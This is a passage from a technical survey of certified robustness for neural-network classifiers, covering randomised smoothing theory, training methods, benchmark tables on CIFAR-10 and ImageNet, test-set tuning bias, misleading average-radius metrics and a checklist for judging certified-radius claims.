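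The worst region consists of the points where the original cloud is densest relative to the shifted one. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

exp((‖δ‖² − 2δ·(z − x)) / 2σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

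For the half-space to contain a share p of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to that boundary, so the share of votes for A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above 1/2 when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, A gets at least 90% of the votes after a change of length 0.5 and at least 61% after a change of length 1.

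The linear classifier from the first section has a flat boundary 1.6 from its input. With σ = 0.8, a noisy copy keeps its label with probability Φ(2), and the formula gives 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, the exact radius. No proof based on p alone can give a larger radius, since the base classifier might be linear. A real network's boundary is usually curved, so its voting classifier may be more robust than the certificate shows.

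Adding noise is also related to Lipschitz networks. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of the exact vote probability, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Averaging over noise therefore limits the sensitivity of any classifier without constraining its weights.

### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the base classifier. The base classifier may give a different label from the vote when run once on the clean input. If a company certifies the voting classifier but deploys only the base classifier to save time, the deployed system has no certificate.

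The certificate applies to the label that would win with infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A deployed system uses a limited number and abstains when no label has a statistically clear lead. Under Cohen and colleagues' prediction rule, the chance of returning any label other than the true winner is at most α. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can therefore rarely change the label, but may be able to force an abstention by moving the input to a point where the votes split almost evenly, so the system needs a safe way to handle abstentions.

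Each certified radius holds with confidence 1 − α. If an operator certifies 50,000 images at α = 0.001, up to 50 certificates could be false on average. Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more copies. But the effect of lowering α is modest. In the example, cutting it to one in a million reduces the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.135. Even for a unanimous vote, doubling the number of copies is enough to keep the ceiling at 3.81σ.

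The procedure treats all labels other than A as a single rival, which is pessimistic when there are many labels. A more general formula uses the probability p_B of the runner-up:

radius = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If A has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, this gives a radius of 0.58σ, while the simpler formula gives none. However, the confidence limits for several labels must now hold at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, show that some earlier work wrongly split α in two. With c labels, each limit should get a risk of α/c. Their method pools the rarely chosen labels, so it needs fewer limits.

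### What voting costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image using 100,000 noisy copies, and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Certification is still slow on faster hardware because base classifiers have grown too. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) needed 14 seconds per input on a recent GPU with only 10,000 copies.

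Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies of the image, but the network still has to run once on each copy. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

Shortcuts that speed up certification can weaken the guarantee. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They run the network once, approximate its response to noise with a linear formula, and draw the votes from a probability distribution fitted to that approximation. Their confidence limit accounts for random variation in those draws, but it applies to the network itself only if the approximation is accurate enough. A buyer would therefore need a proved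 bound on the approximation error before treating the result as a certificate.

### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary one gives poor results because it was not trained on such noisy images. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, smoothed a standard CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5. Its accuracy was zero on at least eight of the ten classes and 98% on one, so the network must have classified nearly all noisy images as that one class.

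The simplest remedy is noise augmentation, which adds noise with the same σ to the training images. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, also uses adversarial training. It searches an ℓ2 ball around each training image for a change that fools the voting classifier, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the changed image.

MACER (2020) trains for a larger certified radius directly. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so MACER averages the network's label probabilities over noisy copies and puts those averages into the radius formula. The loss combines a classification term with a penalty on correctly classified images whose estimated radius is too small. MACER does not need to run an attack at every training step.

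Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found that the leading training methods increased the vote share on easy images but reduced it on hard ones, compared with noise augmentation. This trade-off raises the average certified radius, a common score in the field.

Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a denoiser that cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier.

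The best denoisers are diffusion models, image generators trained to estimate the noise in an image at many noise levels. The system picks the level that matches σ, rescales the noisy copy to suit the model, and removes the estimated noise in one step. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the result is

denoised image = clean image + σ · (true noise − estimated noise),

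with both noises measured in units of σ. Any error in the estimate therefore reaches the classifier multiplied by σ, and can produce images unlike those it was trained on. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further by adjusting the noise with a gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify, and then fine-tuning on the result.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

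The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, as compiled by Hedayatnia and colleagues. The first three rows come from the original papers.

| Training of the base classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| MACER | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
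| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| The same with adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

An off-the-shelf classifier with a denoiser in front of it does about as well as a network trained on noisy inputs. SmoothAdv, from 2019, still leads at radii up to 0.5, and fine-tuning with adversarial noise works best at larger radii.

Smoothing was the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet images. Its results there have improved greatly since 2019:

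| ImageNet system | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| The same with adversarial noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% at radius 1 has a margin of error of about nine points. It is still far above the 22.4% for LipNeXt, the 2-billion-parameter Lipschitz network from the previous section. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 0.42, while two of the smoothing methods certify about 63% at the larger radius of 0.5. But LipNeXt needs only one pass through the network, and its certificate does not depend on random sampling.

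The rows overstate what a single classifier can do, because they use the best σ for each radius. In the last ImageNet row, the first two figures come from a classifier with 79% clean accuracy, and the last two come from one with 68%.

### Choosing the noise level

To certify a radius ε, the lower limit p has to reach Φ(ε/σ). For ε = 0.5, that is 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1. More noise lowers the share of votes required but makes each copy harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev measured the overall effect on CIFAR-10, using a diffusion denoiser, an ordinary classifier and 10,000 copies:

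| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. With 10,000 copies, the ceiling is 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. A developer with a fixed target radius should rule out any σ whose ceiling is below that radius, then compare the rest on validation images.

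The best noise level σ varies between images, but simply choosing one for each image invalidates the proof, because changing the image could change σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev therefore choose σ by smoothed classification too. One vote selects σ and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second vote selects the label and certifies a radius for it. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two votes share the allowed failure probability α.

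This takes 60% longer and helps mainly at large radii. On CIFAR-10, even after fine-tuning, the adaptive system certifies 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 34.2% at 0.75, less than the ordinary classifier with σ fixed at 0.5. At radius 2 it certifies 6.7%, more than any fixed setting in the table. On ImageNet it is within about four percentage points of a fixed σ of 0.5 at radii up to 1.5, and it certifies 17% of images at radius 2, where the fixed setting certifies none.

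### How noise erases narrow regions

Large σ also changes which labels the voting classifier can give. Suppose the base classifier answers A only within a strip of width 1, and B on both sides. At the centre of the strip, a noisy copy gets label A with probability 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1. With exact probabilities, this gives:

| σ | Share of votes for A at the centre | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 0.45 |
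| 0.3 | 90.4% | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 49.5% | None; B wins |

When the noise level σ is above about 0.74, the voting classifier does not return A for any input. More noise reduces the certified radius here because noisy copies of the input fall outside the A region on both sides, whereas near a single flat boundary the exact radius does not depend on σ.

Enclosed regions are even more vulnerable in high dimensions. The noise has a length of about σ√d for d input values, or about 13.9 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25. If the base classifier correctly answered A within a distance of 10 from an image and B beyond it, it would label almost every noisy copy B. The voting classifier would then get the image wrong, even though the base classifier has a robustness radius of 10 there.

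Noise also lowers accuracy unequally across real classes. In Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments with noise-augmented CIFAR-10 networks, raising σ from 0.12 to 1 cut the worst class's accuracy from 67.8% to 20.8% and the best class's from 93.4% to 72.8%. Among correctly classified images, the average certified radius rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. But when misclassified images count as zero, the average peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that training on noise does not necessarily prevent shrinking. A developer should check each class's accuracy at the chosen σ, especially if a rare class matters most.

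### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink with dimension

An ℓ∞ ball of radius r in d dimensions is a cube whose corners lie r√d from its centre. As *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes, a smoothing certificate therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius equal to its ℓ2 radius divided by √d. The divisor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a typical ImageNet input.

On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. SmoothAdv certifies 63.4% of images at the larger ℓ2 radius of 0.5, close to the 65.08% that the interval-trained network AD-CERT reached at 2/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best of Sun, Mao and Vechev's systems certifies only about 9% of images at 1.75, while AD-CERT certifies 35.84% at 8/255. On ImageNet, 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2,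 more than three times the full range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise do little to increase the certified ℓ∞ radius in high dimensions. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of at least the order of ε√d at almost every pixel. According to *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), the radius from Gaussian noise scales with d almost as well as possible. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar limit for any certificate that uses only the vote shares. A proof could in principle get past these limits by using more information about the base classifier, but it would not apply to every network.

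Dimension restricts ℓ2 radii less. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius of 5/√d times a length that contains most of the noise, and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, however, that length grows like σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate a larger σ, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information and the noise partly averages out.

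### Text and language models

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, but the vote can use other kinds of randomness, such as hiding most of the words in each copy. Suppose a classifier labels a 100-word message by voting over copies that each show ten words chosen at random. If an attacker replaces four words, about 65% of the copies show none of the replacements, so at most 35% of the votes can change. A label that started with at least 90% of the votes keeps at least 55% and still wins. With five replacements, up to 42% of the votes could change, so a label that started with 90% could fall to 48% and is no longer guaranteed to win.

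The radius here is the number of replaced words, and the argument does not cover attackers who insert or delete words. The radius also does not measure changes in meaning, which a single replaced word can reverse. A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels to vote on, so the vote has to be about a property of the answer, such as whether the model refused a request. The certificate then covers only that property.

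Some systems use a language model but add noise to numerical inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes such a detector. Its ℓ2 certificate covers changes to network traffic features up to a limit on their total size, but not changes to the wording of a prompt. In tests, the share of attacks that the detector withstood exceeded its certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to a cautious confidence limit based on only 200 noisy copies. Part of the gap may instead reflect weak attacks and easier inputs, because the attacks were designed against a different model and the attack figures exclude inputs that the detector already got wrong.

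## Tuning until the certificate passes, and checking the result

Every method described so far has settings that someone must choose, such as the weight of the verified loss, the length of the ramp or the noise level σ. Developers usually choose them by trial and error, in a loop like this:

1. Fix the norm and the radius ε according to what the task needs.
2. Train a network with one choice of settings.
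3. Measure its clean accuracy, and estimate its certified accuracy with a fast, incomplete verifier.
4. Change the settings and train again, until the computing budget runs out.
5. Run a complete verifier on the best few networks and report the results.

A developer who instead lowers ε until enough inputs pass learns what the network can do, which may be less than the task requires.

### What selection does to proofs and percentages

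A proof about a network is equally valid whether the developer trained only that network or chose it as the best of 300. The same is true of a radius that a deployed system computes for a new input.

Verifier bugs are an exception, because a search that rewards networks for passing a verifier also rewards any network that passes because of a bug in it.

Certified accuracy is more vulnerable to selection because it estimates how often proofs will succeed on new inputs. Suppose 100 networks all have a true certified accuracy of 65%, and a developer measures each on a separate sample of 10,000 images. The measurements will typically be off by about half a point, and the highest of the 100 will average about 66.2%. The extra 1.2 points are due to chance and will disappear on new images. Real networks share a test set and tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove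 it.

### Comparing fronts instead of single settings

Kaulen and colleagues build a Pareto front for each training method to compare the methods across their whole range of clean and certified accuracy. A network is on the front if no other network in the search is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

They tuned 12 to 14 settings at once with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Each method got three searches of 100 trials on each benchmark. The table compares networks from these fronts with the earlier tuned results of Mao and colleagues. Each cell gives the change in clean accuracy, then in certified accuracy, in percentage points.

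| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | +1.7 / 0.0 | +2.5 / +0.1 | +5.4 / +1.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | +8.7 / +3.8 | +4.2 / +1.8 | +2.4 / +0.1 |
| SABR | +2.3 / +0.8 | +3.4 / −1.1 | +11.5 / +6.5 |
| MTL-IBP | +1.1 / +0.1 | −0.1 / −0.1 | +3.8 / +2.9 |

The baselines that Mao and colleagues had retuned were therefore still under-tuned in many cases. On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network reaches 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy. The newer AD-CERT, which its developers say they tuned minimally, has almost the same clean accuracy but only 28.19% certified accuracy.

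Progress has been slight at a radius of 8/255. All four methods contribute to the combined front there, and plain IBP is among the best choices for a developer who puts clean accuracy first. The highest certified accuracy the paper lists at this radius is 35.74% for MTL-IBP, compared with 35.35% for IBP. At the two smaller radii, SABR is better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy.

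A front also shows what each compromise costs. Three of the SABR networks at 2/255 have these results:

| Clean | Certified |
|---|---|
| 83.10% | 60.03% |
| 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 79.90% | 64.49% |

The second network loses 1.1 points of clean accuracy relative to the first and gains 4.1 points of certified accuracy. The third loses another 2.1 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.4 points of certified accuracy. Few buyers would want the third network, but a paper competing on certified accuracy would report that one.

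### Which settings matter

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in predicted performance comes from each setting. As expected, the weight of the IBP loss in MTL-IBP and the size of the small box in SABR had a large influence on every benchmark. Several settings that earlier work had fixed also mattered.

One is κ, the weight of the clean loss in IBP and CROWN-IBP training. Recent work had dropped the clean loss and trained on the verified loss alone. For the IBP network in the middle of the front at 2/255, the clean loss still has about two-thirds of the weight at the end of training.

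The training radius is another setting to tune, and it need not equal the test radius. The SABR network with 64.11% certified accuracy was trained at about 1.5 times the test radius, and its training attacks searched a ball whose radius was scaled up by a further factor of 2.85. The certificate still covers only 2/255, because that is the radius the verifier checked. Training at a larger radius probably helps by leaving some margin for the verifier.

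Some of the best settings lie at the edge of the search range. On TinyImageNet, the listed MTL-IBP networks have an IBP weight of about 0.001, the smallest value allowed, so better settings may lie outside the range.

A developer with fewer resources can start from good published settings and vary only the main trade-off parameter. Kaulen and colleagues tried this for MTL-IBP with 20 values of the IBP weight. The full search matched the resulting front and, at 2/255, beat it in places. Twenty runs may be enough for a standard benchmark, but only because someone else has already tuned the other settings.

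### Verifying cheaply during the search

A complete verifier is too slow to run on every candidate, so Kaulen and colleagues scored networks with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, and used α,β-CROWN only on the final candidates. When a developer compares different training methods, these quick scores can lead them to pick the network with the weaker guarantee. With published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN certified 53.21% of images for an IBP network and 46.29% for a SABR network. Yet full verification had certified 62.84% for the original SABR network, and attacks showed that the IBP network could not exceed 57.50%.

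Quick scores work better within one method. The rank correlation between the quick and full results (1 means the rankings agree completely, about 0 means they are unrelated) averaged 0.76, and it was at least 0.84 for every method at 8/255. It was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, though over just ten networks. At small radii, a developer should therefore fully verify several of the top-ranked networks instead of trusting the quick ranking.

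Shorter time limits make full verification practical. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, fully verifying the MTL-IBP finalists at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, compared with 237 hours for the search. A limit of 100 seconds cut verification to 208 hours and left the front nearly unchanged. For SABR, verification time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. The paper describes these savings as more than tenfold, but they are six- to sevenfold. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be 250 seconds.

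A short time limit slightly lowers the percentages because slow proofs don't finish. A sensible plan is to rank the finalists with a short limit, then verify the chosen network with a long one. Cutting the number of trials worsened the fronts more than cutting the time limit did.

### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in certified training commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but called the practice "clearly problematic". They then repeated their searches for settings on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images set aside for validation, and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set.

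At 2/255, the fronts tuned on validation images were worse than those tuned on test images for every method, and at 8/255 they were almost always worse. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these methods work on new images. But part of the gap may arise because setting aside a fifth of the training images leaves fewer to learn from, unless the developer retrains on all of them before the final test.

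*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) studies the problem in machine learning generally, using 36,000 trained model variants. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy significantly on every benchmark, but the gain was small compared with the effect of splitting the data differently. Even a small gain matters in certified training, where the leading methods are often less than a point apart. Tuning on the test set also favours whichever method had more trials, because each trial is another chance to score well by luck.

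A developer can avoid biasing the result by choosing settings on validation images, then running the final verification once on images not used in any of those choices. Researchers have for years used CIFAR-10's test set to choose the settings they publish, so a developer who starts from those settings inherits some of this bias. A buyer can avoid it by verifying the model on new images collected from the intended use.

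### How large a lead has to be

Even without any tuning, a percentage measured on a sample is uncertain. For a certified accuracy of 65% on 10,000 images, the standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0048,

or 0.48 percentage points. The true figure will usually lie within two standard errors, so between about 64% and 66%. With 500 images, the standard error is 2.1 points.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues report 65.08% for AD-CERT and 64.41% for MTL-IBP, a gap of 0.67 points. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap would be 0.68 points, and two equally good networks would differ by at least this gap about a third of the time.

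Both networks were tested on the same images, so the comparison should be paired. Only the images that exactly one network certifies help show which is better. The gap between the networks is 67 images, and its standard error, in images, is roughly the square root of the number of images that exactly one network certifies.

| Images that only one network certifies | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
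|---|---|---|
| 4,565 (expected if successes were unrelated) | 0.68 points | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 points | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 points | 2.1 |
| 500 | 0.22 points | 3.0 |

The lead is convincing by the usual standard of about two standard errors only if the networks differ on fewer than about 1,170 images. The published totals don't show that number, so papers should include the result for each image.

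A paired comparison shows which of two trained networks is better, but not which training method is better, because retraining the same network with different random numbers also changes the result. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points over three runs, so they ignore smaller differences. This threshold is lenient, because the difference between two single runs can have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. When they retrained the networks on their own fronts, some were worse than others on both measures, which means those networks had been on the fronts by luck.

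Verification also adds a little noise. Melis and colleagues list AD-CERT at 65.08% in one table and 65.20% in another, with identical clean accuracy. They probably verified the same network twice, with a dozen proofs finishing within the time limit in only one run.

### Why average certified radius misleads

Certified accuracy at one ε does not measure how far beyond ε the proofs extend. Papers on randomised smoothing often report the average certified radius instead, counting misclassified inputs as zero. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the network and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten based the claim on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

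Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that gives every input the same label can have an arbitrarily high average certified radius. Suppose half the inputs belong to each of two classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. A constant classifier gets half the inputs right, with unanimous votes on each. A second classifier gets every input right, with 90% of the votes on each.

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with 90% of votes everywhere |
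|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows. The second classifier's average approaches a limit of 1.28, while the constant classifier's keeps rising.

This growth is too slow to matter on a ten-class task. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies per image, a constant classifier would have an average certified radius of 0.38 on CIFAR-10, less than the 0.534 that simple noise augmentation reaches. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image to beat the best published average of 0.844. Raising σ to 10 with 100,000 copies would also beat it, with an average of 3.8, but comparisons normally hold σ fixed.

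The more serious problem is how the average weights different inputs. The certified radius is r = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the lower limit on the winning label's vote share. Its slope is

dr/dp = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the height of the Gaussian bell curve. As p approaches 1, that height approaches zero and the slope grows without limit. It is 2.5σ at a vote share of 50%, 38σ at 99% and about 2,500σ at 99.99%. Below 50% the correct label earns no radius at all, so small improvements on hard images count for nothing. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising one image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the average as raising another's from zero to 76%.

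They tested this by training networks to exploit the average. Partway through training, they discarded the images on which the network did worst, 20% of them at σ = 0.5. They then showed the network the easy images more often and searched for noise that would still fool it on those images. On CIFAR-10, this gave the highest average at all three noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5 the average was 0.760, a negligible lead over the previous best of 0.757, but at σ = 1 it was 0.844, compared with a previous best of 0.815. Discarding hard images alone gave only 0.627 at σ = 0.5.

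The full accuracy-radius curve shows what changed. These are the certified accuracies at σ = 0.5, in per cent:

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| Training for the average | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

The second network does better at large radii, so a buyer who needs a radius of 1 should prefer it, but one who needs only 0.25 should choose the first network despite its much lower average (0.562).

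Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius when the number of copies and α are fixed. If these vary, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of vote shares, measured with many copies. A reader can then work out the certified accuracy for any number of copies and any α without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires a vote share of about 81%. One of their networks reaches that share on 31.6% of images, which is its expected certified accuracy.

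A low quantile of the radii is another useful summary. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose the largest radius at which a chosen share of correctly classified inputs, such as 95%, is robust. The user picks an acceptable failure rate instead of ε. In their experiments, they needed about 200 inputs to tell reliably which of two networks was better, or 100 if they assumed the radii followed a log-normal distribution.

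This measure is strict. AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255 withstands attacks on only 86% of the images it classifies correctly, so its 95% radius must be below 2/255. The measure also excludes misclassified inputs, so any report of it must also give clean accuracy.

### Choosing the noise after seeing the votes

With randomised smoothing, choosing the largest of several certified radii can invalidate the certificate. Suppose an operator certifies an input at ten noise levels, each with a failure probability of up to α = 0.001, and keeps the largest radius. The chance that at least one of the ten certificates is false can be almost 1%, ten times the stated risk. With 100 candidates it can approach 10%. The risk grows in the same way if the operator picks among several models.

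The simplest correction is to divide α by the number of candidates. For ten candidates and 100,000 copies, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. Alternatively, the operator can choose a candidate using one batch of noisy copies and certify it with a new batch at the full α. A developer who picks one σ for the whole system on validation images needs no correction if the certificates use new noise. False certificates then hardly affect the measured certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues found a negligible difference between this figure and a lower bound that allows for false certificates.

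Neither correction is enough if the system picks σ separately for each input. Take the earlier example of a base classifier that answers A in a strip of width 1 and B on both sides. The system uses σ = 0.2 or σ = 0.8, whichever gives the larger radius, and knows the vote shares exactly:

| Position | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.8 | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the strip | A, radius 0.45 | B, radius 0.06 | A |
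| 0.4 from the centre | A, radius 0.10 | B, radius 0.16 | B |

At the centre, the system reports a radius of 0.45, but a change of 0.4 flips its answer. Each certificate holds for the voting classifier with its σ, but the system switches between two classifiers. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains that the proof requires the same noise distribution at the original and the changed input.

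Allowing σ to vary only slowly leaves little room to tune it for each input. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calculates that on CIFAR-10, with a vote share of 99%, σ could vary by less than 4% within the certified ball. According to the paper, methods that optimise σ for each input are unlikely to stay within that limit. One partial fix is to store earlier inputs and prevent later answers from contradicting their certificates, but this protects only the current session. The two-vote system of Sun and colleagues avoids the problem by certifying the choice of σ too.

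### Judging a claimed radius

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to assess neural networks (ISO, 2023). Under the standard, an assessment can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. ISO intends the methodology to complement statistical testing. The standard's contents list includes a property and a criterion for each of stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, and a certified radius is a claim about stability.

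Someone who has to decide what a particular claim is worth can work through these checks:

1. Find the norm and the units. Many networks rescale their inputs before the first layer, and on CIFAR-10 a radius stated in rescaled units can look about four times as large as in ordinary ones.
2. Ask who chose ε, for what reason, and whether they chose it before seeing the results. The reason should include evidence that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball.
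3. Identify what the proof covers. It should name the final weights, the verifier and its version, the numerical precision and the time limit, and count timeouts as failures. For smoothing, it should give σ, α, the number of noisy copies and the rate of abstention, and the deployed system must actually take the vote.
4. Ask how many networks the developer tried and which data guided the choice. Trust only percentages from data that played no part in it, and work out their standard error.
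5. Ask for clean accuracy and the full accuracy-radius curve of the one network on offer, not a curve that takes the best σ at each radius.
6. Look at each class separately. A CIFAR-10 class has only 1,000 test images, so the standard error can be as high as 1.6 points, but that is precise enough to reveal a class that the network has largely given up on.
7. Attack the deployed system within the certified radii. A successful attack on a deterministic certificate proves that something is wrong with the proof, the code or the arithmetic. With smoothing, a few false certificates are possible, so the failures should be no more frequent than α allows.
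8. Have an independent verifier recheck a random sample of the proofs. If it confirms all of 300, the buyer can be 95% confident that it would confirm at least 99% of the rest. A timeout in the second verifier leaves that proof unconfirmed but does not refute it.

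## When the correct class changes inside the certified radius

Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line divided into stripes of width w, and the correct label alternates between A and B from one stripe to the next. A developer wants the highest possible certified accuracy at radius r, where the ball around an input x runs from x − r to x + r.

### How tuning can favour a constant answer

A model that classifies every input correctly changes its answer at every edge between stripes, so no input within r of an edge can be certified at radius r. This excludes a length r at each end of every stripe, which leaves a certified accuracy of 1 − 2r/w. A model that always answers A is correct on half the inputs, and its answer never changes, so its certified accuracy is 1/2 at any radius.

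No model can beat the better of these two. Certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so if two neighbouring stripes both contain certified inputs, a gap of at least 2r between them contains none. The model can instead give up on a stripe, which loses the whole width w but recovers up to 4r by removing the gaps at the stripe's two edges.

When r is below w/4, giving up a stripe costs more than it saves, so the best model keeps them all and loses 2r per stripe. When r is above w/4, giving up stripes pays until no gaps remain, which happens once the model has given up every other stripe. The loss is then half the line. Ignoring the two ends of the line,

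best certified accuracy = max(1 − 2r/w, 1/2).

| Radius | Model that follows the stripes | Model that always answers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1w | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2w | 60% | 50% |
| 0.25w | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4w | 20% | 50% |

For r ≥ w/4, no model has higher certified accuracy than one that always gives the same answer. A developer who tunes for certified accuracy at 0.4w will therefore end up with a model that ignores its input, even though the other model is right at every point on the line. This happens because certified accuracy penalises any change of answer inside the ball, including a correct one. Clean accuracy would reveal the problem here, since it is 50% for the constant model and 100% for the other.

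By the same reasoning, labeling any stripe narrower than 4r as the neighboring class raises certified accuracy. The problem is harder to notice when the stripes have unequal widths. If the A stripes are nine times as wide as the B stripes, a constant model that always predicts A has 90% clean and certified accuracy.

### Digits that change inside a certified ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the correct class can change inside the certified radius of real certificates. They searched perturbation balls for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are the reverse of ordinary ones because the alteration changes the input's correct label but not the model's answer.

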